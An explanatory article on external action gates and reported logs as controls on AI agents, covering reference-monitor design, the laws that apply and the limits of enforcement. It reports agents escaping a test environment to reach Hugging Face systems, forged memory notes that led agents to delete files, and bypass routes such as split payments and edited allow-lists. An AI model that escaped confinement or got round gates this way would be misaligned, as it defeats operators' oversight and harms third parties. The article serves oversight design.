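# External action gates and reported logs as controls on deployed AI agents

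## What an external gate and a reported log are

An external action gate is a component that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can affect, and blocks an action until a stated condition is met. A reported log is a record of what the agent did and tried to do, sent at intervals to a party that can impose consequences. A car's alcohol interlock combines the two. It keeps the engine off until the driver passes a breath test, and it stores the results for an authority to read later. Engineers and regulators now discuss the same combination for AI agents that pay bills, change databases or send messages on an organisation's behalf.

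The need for these controls became pressing in 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test environment without direct internet access used a chain of software flaws and exposed credentials to reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Subjects, Not Authors*, 2026). Two months earlier, six cyber-security agencies from five countries had published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to assume that they may behave unexpectedly.

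### Agents and actions

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes the textbook definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This is broad enough that it arguably includes a thermostat. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) comes closer to what companies now deploy. It describes a system that receives a task in ordinary language and works through a series of actions, with a language model determining which actions to take, in what order and how many during the task. Two runs of the same task may therefore involve quite different sequences of actions.

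A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as an email client, a payment service or a command line. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and the values to use, such as the supplier to pay and the amount. The software around the model, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the "harness", then carries out the request. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on permission checks, counts any AI model with tool access as an agent. This broad definition suits gates because a single request can move money.

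An action is the effect an agent has, as distinct from the text that led to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what the model outputs, what the agent decides and what the agent does. If a model writes "this invoice looks due", no money has moved. A payment request is still only a proposal, and the action is the transfer itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* calls the line between decision and action the execution boundary, and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible. Reading a customer file is also an action, but the case for a gate is strongest where an action changes something and is hard to undo. IMDA's guidance contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the firm.

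### An instruction inside the agent, a block outside it

The simplest way to keep an agent from paying without permission is for the operator to write "ask before paying" into its standing instructions. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes, as distinct from the developer, who built the model. Kaptein and colleagues consider a very similar rule about emails with customer data. They conclude that the rule makes a violation less likely but doesn't enforce anything, because nothing blocks the forbidden request if the model produces it anyway.

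The weakness arises because the standing instructions, the agent's stored memory and the results of its tools all enter the model as one sequence of text (Leong, 2026, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*). An invoice that contains the line "finance has already approved this, pay today" arrives by the same channel as the rule it contradicts, and the model cannot verify the claim from the text alone. In one of Leong's tests, an agent with a file-deletion tool had two notes in its memory, one to preserve the files and a forged one, under an official-looking header, to delete them. Three models released in 2025 called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. The standing instructions in that test did not forbid deletion. In a separate test, where they did forbid it and the wording of the attack varied, the rate of calls to the deletion tool across 15 models was 1.76%.

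Clear instructions can therefore prevent many violations, sometimes more than code does. In the delegation experiments of *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents given a detailed "constitutional" prompt committed no violations in 384 runs, fewer than agents under a guard that ran as program code. The two set-ups also differed in how much policy information they gave, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a prompt instead of code. At 95% confidence, zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8% under conditions like those of the experiment, which would mean up to about eight violations a month for an agent that makes a thousand payments a month.

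A gate differs from other controls in that its refusal does not depend on the model, not in having a low violation rate. The gate compares the amount in the request with a number, and no text in an invoice can alter that comparison. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that if the check is deterministic, contains no language model and stands in the path of every action, then no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that the check denies. The model can still propose the forbidden payment any number of times. The result depends on these conditions, above all the requirement that no other path leads to the same effect, which engineers call complete mediation.

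A check written in code is not external if it runs inside the agent's own process, as checks do in many agent frameworks. Kaptein and colleagues class such checks as self-regulation. An agent that can write code could in principle write code to bypass them, and nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent.

### The five parts, and who imposes them

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent reads and pays incoming invoices. The agent may pay known suppliers up to 1,000 euros. Any other payment needs a grant (a signed permission for a specified action) from the finance office. A log goes to an outside auditor each month.

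The scheme has five parts: an agent, a gate, a condition, a log and an overseer. The agent proposes payments. The gate is a small program on a separate machine, and only it holds the bank credentials. It opens only if the condition is met: either the supplier is listed and the amount is at most 1,000 euros, or there is a valid grant. The gate writes one log entry for every request, including those it refuses. The overseer receives the log and can impose consequences. Here the overseer is the auditor, but elsewhere it might be a regulator or a unit inside the firm that does not answer to the purchasing department.

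An invoice for 640 euros arrives from the firm's paper supplier. The agent matches it to an order and submits a payment request with the supplier's number, the amount and the invoice number. The gate checks that the supplier is on a list maintained by the finance office and that the amount is under the 1,000-euro limit, then sends the transfer to the bank without anyone having looked at the payment. It then logs the time, the request, the rule that applied and the outcome.

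The next invoice is for 4,200 euros, from a repair firm that is not on the list. The agent sends the same kind of request. The gate finds neither a listed supplier nor a grant, so it refuses the request, returns the reason to the agent and logs the refusal. The task has failed. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), which also uses an invoice program in its demonstration, points out that such a failure can be successful enforcement.

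The agent can now forward the invoice to the finance office. If an officer signs a grant for 4,200 euros to that payee, valid for a week, the agent attaches the grant to a second request. The gate then checks the signature, payee, amount and date before it pays. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) compares such an agent to a courier: it collects evidence and carries it to the gate, but cannot fabricate any because it does not hold the signing keys.

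A law, a regulator's licence, a contract or the firm's own policy can require an external gate and a reported log. Under a contract, for example, the firm's bank or insurer might insist on a gate before it accepts payments that software initiates. The source of the requirement determines who can loosen it. A firm can raise its own limit from 1,000 euros to 10,000 in an afternoon, but it needs the regulator's agreement to raise a limit in its licence. The agent itself should have no say. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. For firms that buy agents from a vendor, IMDA suggests setting out security duties in the contract and checking that the product logs tool calls; if it does not, the firm should choose another product or give the agent less to do.

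### Four kinds of condition

What a gate checks falls into four kinds:

- Approval by a person: a finance officer signs for the 4,200-euro repair.
- A credential or licence in force: a prescription for a controlled drug goes out only while the prescriber's registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration is valid.
- A measurable limit: no payment above 1,000 euros, or no more than 25,000 dollars in a day.
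- A state of the world: new software goes live only after it has passed its tests, and a share order goes out only while the market is open.

The drug and software cases come from Salfeld-Nebgen. The daily cap comes from a sample permission file in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such gates. IMDA's guidance proposes human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as payments and permanent deletions, and outliers such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

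In practice, the kinds of gate differ in where they get their facts. An amount is in the request itself, and the gate can keep a running total for the day. A licence or test result is recorded in someone else's system, and Salfeld-Nebgen criticises ordinary tool-call filters for never consulting such records. Salfeld-Nebgen's design requires a signed statement from each outside source, tied to the specific action and with an expiry time. A person can weigh things that no rule anticipated, but people are slow, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces too much context under time pressure may end up approving actions without properly checking them.

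One gate can combine several kinds of condition. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy for releasing software requires passed tests, test coverage of at least 80%, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Meeting one condition does not remove the need to meet the others. In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, a human approval does not widen the agent's permissions. By that logic, if the purchasing agent has no authority to pay salaries, the gate would still block a salary payment that a finance officer had signed.

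### Preventing and recording

A gate checks an action before it is executed, and a log records it afterwards. In *Faramesh*, another paper from a company with its own gate, Fatmi (2026) states that systems that record effects after execution cannot prevent them. If an agent has sent 4,200 euros to a fraudster, even a perfect log entry does not recover the money.

The gate checks only what its condition covers. Suppose the paper supplier sends a bill for 3,000 euros and the agent pays it in three transfers of 1,000. The gate works as specified and passes each transfer, so the firm pays three times its limit without a signature. The month's log lets an auditor spot three equal payments to one supplier on one day and ask about them, and the firm then adds a daily cap. The auditor can also use the log to prove that the firm paid an unlisted supplier, or the firm can use it to prove that a named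 officer signed for the payment. The strength of that proof depends on who writes the log and who could change it, which is one reason the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have no write access to logs.

The log should include refusals as well as payments. If the gate refuses a 1,050-euro payment to the same supplier forty times in a month, the limit is probably too low and the gate has probably been producing false blocks, which are legitimate actions that it stops. The same number of refusals spread across forty unknown payees would have a different explanation.

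With a log but no gate, an attack can also go unnoticed for some time. The Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent, much like the one above, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under the trusted agent's identity, the log entries look legitimate, which delays detection. A gate with the 1,000-euro rule would have held every larger payment until someone in finance signed, even though it would not have recognised the attacker either.

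IMDA's guidance ranks levels of human involvement, and the two controls correspond to adjacent levels. At one level, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the next, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The purchasing agent operates at both, with its large payments at the first level and its small ones at the second.

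### When the gate cannot check

Sometimes the gate cannot check an action, for example because the supplier list is offline or the service that verifies the finance office's signatures has crashed. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, while a fail-open gate lets it through. Uchibeke makes fail-closed the default and allows operators to switch to fail-open during development or migration, provided the log records the override. Fatmi extends the fail-closed rule to cases where the policy or information about the context is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

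A gate that fails closed blocks legitimate actions during an outage. If the supplier list is down all Friday, the 640-euro paper invoice waits along with everything else. Failing open is riskier than it seems, because anyone who can cause an outage can then get past the gate. For payments the choice is fairly easy, since a late payment does less harm than a fraudulent one. It is harder for an agent that closes a valve when pressure rises, because blocking that action may be dangerous. An operator can split the rule so that small payments to listed suppliers go through during an outage and large ones wait.

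The same choice arises if the gate cannot write its log entry. It can pay anyway and leave a gap in the auditor's record, or hold the payment until the entry is safely stored.

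## What laws, official guidance and proposals now require

The firm in the invoice example designed its own gate, set the limit of 1,000 euros and picked the auditor. It could instead have given the agent the bank password and kept no log of the agent's requests. Bookkeeping law would still have required a record of each payment, but neither the EU's AI Act nor any US federal statute on AI would have required the gate.

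It is largely true that no general statute yet requires both a gate on an agent's actions and periodic logs to a regulator, though the EU's rules on police use of face recognition come close. A law that requires a block before the action, a log, or regular delivery of the log to an authority often leaves out the others.

### The EU AI Act: logs and oversight, but no gate

The relevant duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems, not to agents as a class. High-risk systems are either safety-related parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I) or systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). An agent that shortlists job applicants is therefore normally high-risk, while one that pays invoices normally isn't, even though it could cause a large financial loss. The Act calls the operator the "deployer"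 and the organisation that puts the system on the market the "provider".

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping rule, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article does not mention tool calls, approvals or refused requests. A provider could argue that a recruitment agent complies if it logs every rejection letter it sends but none that a gate stopped. That log would be weak for an auditor, who learns a good deal from blocked actions.

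Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a firm that rents its agent as an online service may have few logs to keep. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose. If logs are kept for only six months, the entries may be gone when a rejected applicant complains in September about a decision made in January.

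Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give an authority access to the logs in response to a reasoned request, but the Act does not require regular delivery, so the authority first needs a reason to ask. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires them to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and to suspend use. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Suspension is a kind of block, but it stops the whole system, and only after someone has noticed a danger. A gate can stop a single payment without anyone having to notice a danger first.

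Article 14, on human oversight, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A supervisor with a dashboard and a stop button could satisfy this without approving any individual action. However, the article also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and level of autonomy. For an agent that takes irreversible steps within seconds, one could reasonably argue that only a gate requiring prior approval is effective, because pressing a stop button a minute later would not undo those steps. But the article leaves the choice of measure open, and a provider could defend a less demanding one.

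These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This rule could matter a great deal for agents, because an operator may replace the underlying language model several times a year. If a replacement does not count as a significant change of design, an agent sold in 2027 could stay outside the duties for years.

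The Omnibus mentions agents in a new annex, which puts "Agentic AI" into a catch-all category of emerging technologies, with its own code. The code only describes which systems a certification body is competent to assess and creates no duty for anyone who runs an agent.

### Face recognition: the nearest thing to a statutory gate

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 5, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority before each live use in a public place. They must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. They must also notify the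 market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, almost three years ahead of the logging duties.

The rules for searching recorded footage are more detailed. Detectives who want to search a month of station recordings for a convicted robber, for example, must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Under Article 14(5), no one may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law treats this check as disproportionate for policing or border control. The system's log must contain the start and end times, the database, the input that produced the match and the identity of the people who checked it. The police must also document the search in the case file, which the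 authorities can request, and submit annual reports on their use of such systems.

This scheme has most of the parts of an external gate with a reported log: a condition, an outside party that grants permission, a log with prescribed contents and an overseer that receives regular reports. The main thing missing is the gate itself, because these articles don't require the software to refuse a search that has no authorisation. A detective who never asks the judge breaks the law but can still run the search. The 48-hour rule goes further by letting the search run lawfully before anyone outside the police has considered it, so a gate built on this rule would have to allow the search first and check for authorisation afterwards.

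The annual report also contains much less detail than a log. Article 26(10) allows police to combine several deployments in one report and to leave out sensitive operational data. An authority could learn from the report that a force ran 300 searches, for example, but it would have to ask for the files to find the one made without an authorisation.

The requirement that two people confirm a match comes closest to a gate, because they must do so before anyone acts on the match. But it controls what officers do with the machine's output, and the machine itself takes no action. If an agent were to freeze a suspect's bank account based on a match, the rule would require the same two confirmations, but someone would still have to build the component that holds the request until both people have confirmed.

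### Guidance on agents, and the standards behind the logs

Official guidance on agents is more specific than the law but has less force. Singapore's 2026 framework and the joint guidance from the six cyber-security agencies are both voluntary. Under both, logs are mainly for the operator's own use, and there is no fixed schedule for sending them to a regulator.

FINRA, the body that supervises US brokerage firms, discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It suggested that firms consider where a human should be in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what the agent can do. The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records still apply when a broker uses an agent, so a firm that ignored the suggestions could break those rules.

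The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It expects the code to have implications for agents and has invited organisations to submit evidence. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's January 2026 report on agents is not formal guidance.

Technical standards may end up determining what a lawful log contains. The two relevant drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither is binding by itself. Under the AI Act, once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching articles, though it may show compliance in another way. Such a standard could specify whether refused requests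 belong in the log, but it could not require providers to send the log to a regulator every month, because the articles contain no such duty.

The standards are also late. The Omnibus gives this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly for this reason.

### The United States: reports from developers, registration for shopping agents

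California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to hire any.

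The quarterly summaries are the closest this law comes to requiring a reported log. They contain a developer's assessment of what its models might do, but do not record individual actions. The law also covers only developers, so a firm that runs a purchasing agent on someone else's model has nothing to report under it.

The most relevant federal text is a bill from Senator Mark Warner. He published a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in June and introduced the bill on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote about it.

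The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice shop, post or change settings for them on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the platform's interface. A platform could refuse agents from unregistered providers, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud and agents whose user has withdrawn consent.

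The registration scheme is an external gate, but it checks only whether an agent may enter, not what it then buys. If a registered agent misreads "book a good hotel" and reserves a suite at 900 dollars a night, the scheme would not stop it. The draft does forbid agents to act against their user's directions or reasonable expectations, and a user could complain to the FTC afterwards.

Registration may not be a demanding test. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a registry for "trusted AI agents", but the draft allows the FTC to let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a certification body then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft does not delay access until the evaluation is finished. Independent certification would add some scrutiny, since the draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider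 or platform. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that even willing providers can fully control their agents, and calls verifying an agent's loyalty to its user a very hard technical problem.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. These agents would bypass the gate because they use the same route as human customers and never reach the interface where the platform would check their registration. A platform may be able to detect some of them, but the registration check would not provide complete mediation.

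The draft requires real-time records of the actions taken for the user, a stricter rule than Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires logs only of relevant events. Users can obtain these records on request, but they can also direct the agent to delete them, which makes the draft weaker than the Act in that respect. Deletion protects privacy, but an investigator comparing many purchases by the same kind of agent may find only the records that users chose to keep.

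The bill would also give the US standards institute, NIST, 180 days to identify or develop technical standards for permissions that are limited in scope and revocable, for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for auditable records. A gate on individual purchases would need all of these too. NIST had already begun to work on agents in early 2026, when it publicly requested information on how to secure them. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

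The table sets out what each text requires or recommends.

| Text | Legal status | Block before the action | Log | Regular delivery to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6) | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, kept at least six months | No, access on request |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, same dates | No, but people must be able to intervene | No | No |
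| AI Act, Article 5 (live face recognition by police) | Law, applies since February 2025 | Prior authorisation, except in urgent cases | No log duty of its own; Article 12 adds one | Notice of each use |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) (searches of recordings) | Law, applies from December 2027 | Authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours | Yes, including a police file | Annual reports, without the logs |
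| California's frontier AI act | Law, in force | No | No | Risk summaries, normally quarterly |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill | Registration before access to a platform | Yes, in real time | No, available to the user |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Recommended for high-stakes actions | Recommended | No |
| Six-agency cyber guidance | Voluntary | Recommended for high-risk actions | Recommended | No |
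| FINRA's report | Creates no new duties | For firms to consider | For firms to consider | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Drafts | No | Would specify content | No |

No row has an unqualified yes in all of the last three columns. The claim therefore holds for these texts, but the word "general" matters because some sectors have long had stricter rules. For example, the US rule on stock-market orders requires a block before an order goes out, including an order that an agent generates. Because the claim is negative, a single contrary statute from any country would refute it.

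*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which also compares AI regulation in six jurisdictions, distinguishes access control from action control. Access control decides what data a system can reach, while action control decides, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Registration under Warner's bill resembles access control, while the 1,000-euro limit is action control. Of the statutes and bills in the table, only the face-recognition rules regulate individual uses in advance, and those uses are searches that a person starts.

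### Proposals: register the agent, then check each act against the law

Several proposals would go further than current law. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has argued that AI agents should be registered, much as companies must register before they do business. An injured party could use the registry to find out whom to sue. Banks and platforms could also check it, though what they learned would depend on what it listed. Warner's draft would register providers, so a platform could confirm that a known company provides the agent. If each agent had its own entry, an authority could withdraw permission from one faulty agent and leave the provider's other agents running.

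Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose combining a registry with a check at the moment of action. They would register AI systems and data as "legal objects", each tied to an identified person or company. Each object would carry cryptographically linked, machine-readable legal terms, which software would evaluate when the agent acts. The terms can include a clause that incorporates the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of the act. The "legal interlock" is the part of the design that handles verdicts and their records.

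For the purchasing agent, this would work roughly as follows. The registry links the agent to the firm. Its terms allow payments of up to 1,000 euros to listed suppliers and also refer to the current sanctions list. On Tuesday a government adds the paper supplier to that list. On Wednesday the agent requests a payment of 640 euros to the supplier, and the check refuses it even though the firm has not changed its own rules. A gate that only compared the amount with the 1,000-euro limit would have allowed the payment.

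The hard part is translating the law into a form software can evaluate. A sanctions list is easy to check because a name is either on it or not. A duty to act with reasonable care is harder, so Blycha and colleagues provide for semantic evaluation alongside deterministic clauses. If a language model does the semantic evaluation, a forged line in an invoice could influence the result for that clause. An operator could reduce this risk by letting the model refuse payments but never approve one that a deterministic clause has refused.

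The interlock is currently only a design. The paper lists drafting and participants outside the framework among its limits, and it leaves a formal threat model, the legislative basis and empirical validation as open questions. Outside participants are a particular difficulty because a supplier or bank that accepts unregistered agents lets them avoid the check. The paper proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, and it discusses making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Such a condition would give the registry far more power than anything in Warner's bill, and a mistaken deregistration could shut down a business overnight.

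### Should the law prescribe the mechanism?

One argument for letting operators choose the mechanism is that agents vary widely. A statute that made every gate fail closed would suit payments but perhaps not safety valves, and one with a separate rule for each kind of agent would be long and soon out of date. Blycha and colleagues expect their survey of current governance tools to have limited long-term use because the tools change so quickly. The EU's experience also supports this argument, since legislators set dates for duties before the technical standards were ready and then had to change the dates.

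The EU AI Act already gives deployers considerable freedom in how they oversee AI systems. Under Article 26(3), they can decide how to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Financial institutions can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have. For a bank that already has payment limits, a second gate designed by an AI regulator might add cost and confusion without stopping many more bad payments.

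Operators also have their own reasons to build gates, since they bear many of the losses from a wrong payment. Contracts can spread good practice without a statute. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers, and to give agents no more access than they need. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised actions by agents foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow its revocation. If courts accept this, negligence law would create something like a duty to have a gate, though only case by case and usually after the harm. Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards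 and monitoring.

The main argument against leaving these controls to operators is that operators do not bear all the losses. The July attack by OpenAI's agents hit Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI had confined them. An operator that sets its own limit can raise it when business is good, and one that holds the only copy of the log decides how much of it anyone else sees until an authority asks for it. Blycha and colleagues add that rules written by the operator alone may determine what an agent can reach but do not settle under whose authority it acts. This matters most when two firms' agents deal with each other, since neither firm can inspect the other's gate.

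There is also some evidence that operators struggle with the lighter duties. According to commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. As evidence of human oversight, companies tend to point to an organisational chart, when they should be able to name a reviewer, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a duty to hand over logs on request achieves little if the company cannot find them, and a company that had to send them every month would discover the problem in the first month.

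On balance, there is a strong case for letting operators choose the software, but a much weaker one for letting them decide everything else. Outsiders have little reason to care whether a gate runs on a separate server or inside the bank's own system, as long as it works. They have more at stake in who may loosen the gate's condition and who receives the log. A statute could fix those two points and leave the engineering open, much as the face-recognition rules name the judge and the annual report without specifying any software. Such a statute would be difficult to apply at scale. California's quarterly summaries come from a handful of very large developers, while a general duty to report logs would cover every firm with an AI purchasing agent, and a regulator that received a million entries a day would need a way to decide which to read.

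## How a gate outside the agent works, and what it cannot enforce

Lawmakers have mostly left building gates to engineers, who have worked on the same problem for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would run hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, described the component that would have to stand between those programs and the data.

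### The reference monitor

Anderson's component, called a reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource. The system must invoke it every time, the programs it controls must have no way to change it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An external action gate is a reference monitor for an agent's tools.

The first requirement is complete mediation, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made a general principle of secure design. The purchasing agent's gate holds the only bank credentials, but if someone has saved the company's card number in a shared folder that the agent can read, the agent can pay by card on the repair firm's website without going through the gate.

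The data behind the rule also has to be protected from change. An agent with no access to the gate's program can still defeat the gate if it can edit the supplier list, for instance because someone gave it the job of updating suppliers' addresses. It could add a payee to the list and then pay it.

Anderson's third requirement, which concerns size, favours simple software. Comparing an amount with a limit and looking up a name take perhaps a few dozen lines of code, which two engineers can read in an afternoon. Nobody can analyse a large language model that way, so a gate that uses one to judge whether a payment looks suspicious fails the requirement, however well the model does in tests. A gate built from simple rules can also become too large to meet the requirement if the finance office adds an exception for every supplier that complains.

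Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system refuses any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. A list of approved suppliers follows this principle, while a list of known fraudsters does not, because it allows payments to anyone who isn't on it. Both lists will contain mistakes. If the finance office leaves an honest supplier off the approved list, the supplier complains and someone corrects it, but a fraudster missing from the other list gets paid.

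This principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because nobody can list in advance every action a model may attempt. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such controls, describes a gate that refuses any type of action nobody has defined and shows it to an operator, who can then write a rule for it. The gate records refusals in a table with one row per type of action instead of one per attempt, since an agent that retries in a loop could otherwise fill it.

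### What a monitor can enforce by watching

A gate that meets all of Anderson's requirements still cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

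Write σ for a complete history of steps, τ for a partial one, and P for the rule that a history must satisfy. A monitor can enforce P only if three conditions hold:

- P judges each history by itself, without comparing it with other histories the program could have produced.
- A violation is final. If τ breaks P, then so does τ followed by anything else.
- A violation shows after finitely many steps. If σ breaks P, then so do the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

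Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some identifiable bad event never happens. "No payment above 1,000 euros without a grant" is an example. A single payment above that amount without a grant breaks the rule at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does afterwards undoes the violation.

Such a rule can depend on earlier actions. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. The firm could likewise stop the purchasing agent from emailing anyone outside the firm once it has opened the payroll folder. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls for nearly the same rule for agents and notes that existing policy engines handle it badly because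 they decide each request independently.

A gate cannot enforce a calendar deadline. Suppose the firm wants every valid invoice paid within 30 days. The gate can block payments, but it cannot cause an invoice to be paid or stop time from passing. Schneider showed that a time limit in seconds can be a safety property and still be unenforceable for this reason. A limit counted in the program's own steps is enforceable because the monitor can halt the program.

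*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalized this by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. One of the paper's example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this policy because it controls logins, even though it doesn't control failures or the clock. Similarly, the gate could hold all payments to a supplier for three days after the finance office changes that supplier's bank details. The paper's other example requires delivery within three time units after a request, which no monitor can enforce.

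The rule "reveal nothing about the firm's balance" fails the first condition, because whether an email leaks information depends on what the agent would have written with a different balance, and the monitor has access only to the email the agent did write. Suppose the agent tells a supplier "we can pay on Tuesday" when the balance is above 50,000 euros and "we can pay on Friday" when it is below. Either email looks harmless, but the supplier learns something about the balance.

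The firm can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails to suppliers after the agent has read the balance. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but stops behaviour that the weaker rule allows. In the extreme case, the rule forbids everything. So while some false blocks come from bad settings, others occur because the gate is approximating a rule that no gate can enforce exactly. Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to allow all compliant behaviour as well as stop every violation, and a gate with the email rule would fail that test.

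Some designs partly overcome these limits. Basin and colleagues describe later research on monitors that can insert actions of their own. A gate of this kind could pay the invoice itself on day 29, but then it initiates payments and needs a control of its own. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a permission can carry a duty, so that an agent may install software on condition that it notifies the head of security. The system registers the duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. This does not force the notification, but an operator could add a rule that a monitor can enforce, blocking the next installation until the notification has gone out.

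### The authorisation function

Uchibeke gives a compact description of what a gate computes:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, arguments and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed file that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. Π is the policy for that type of action. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L.

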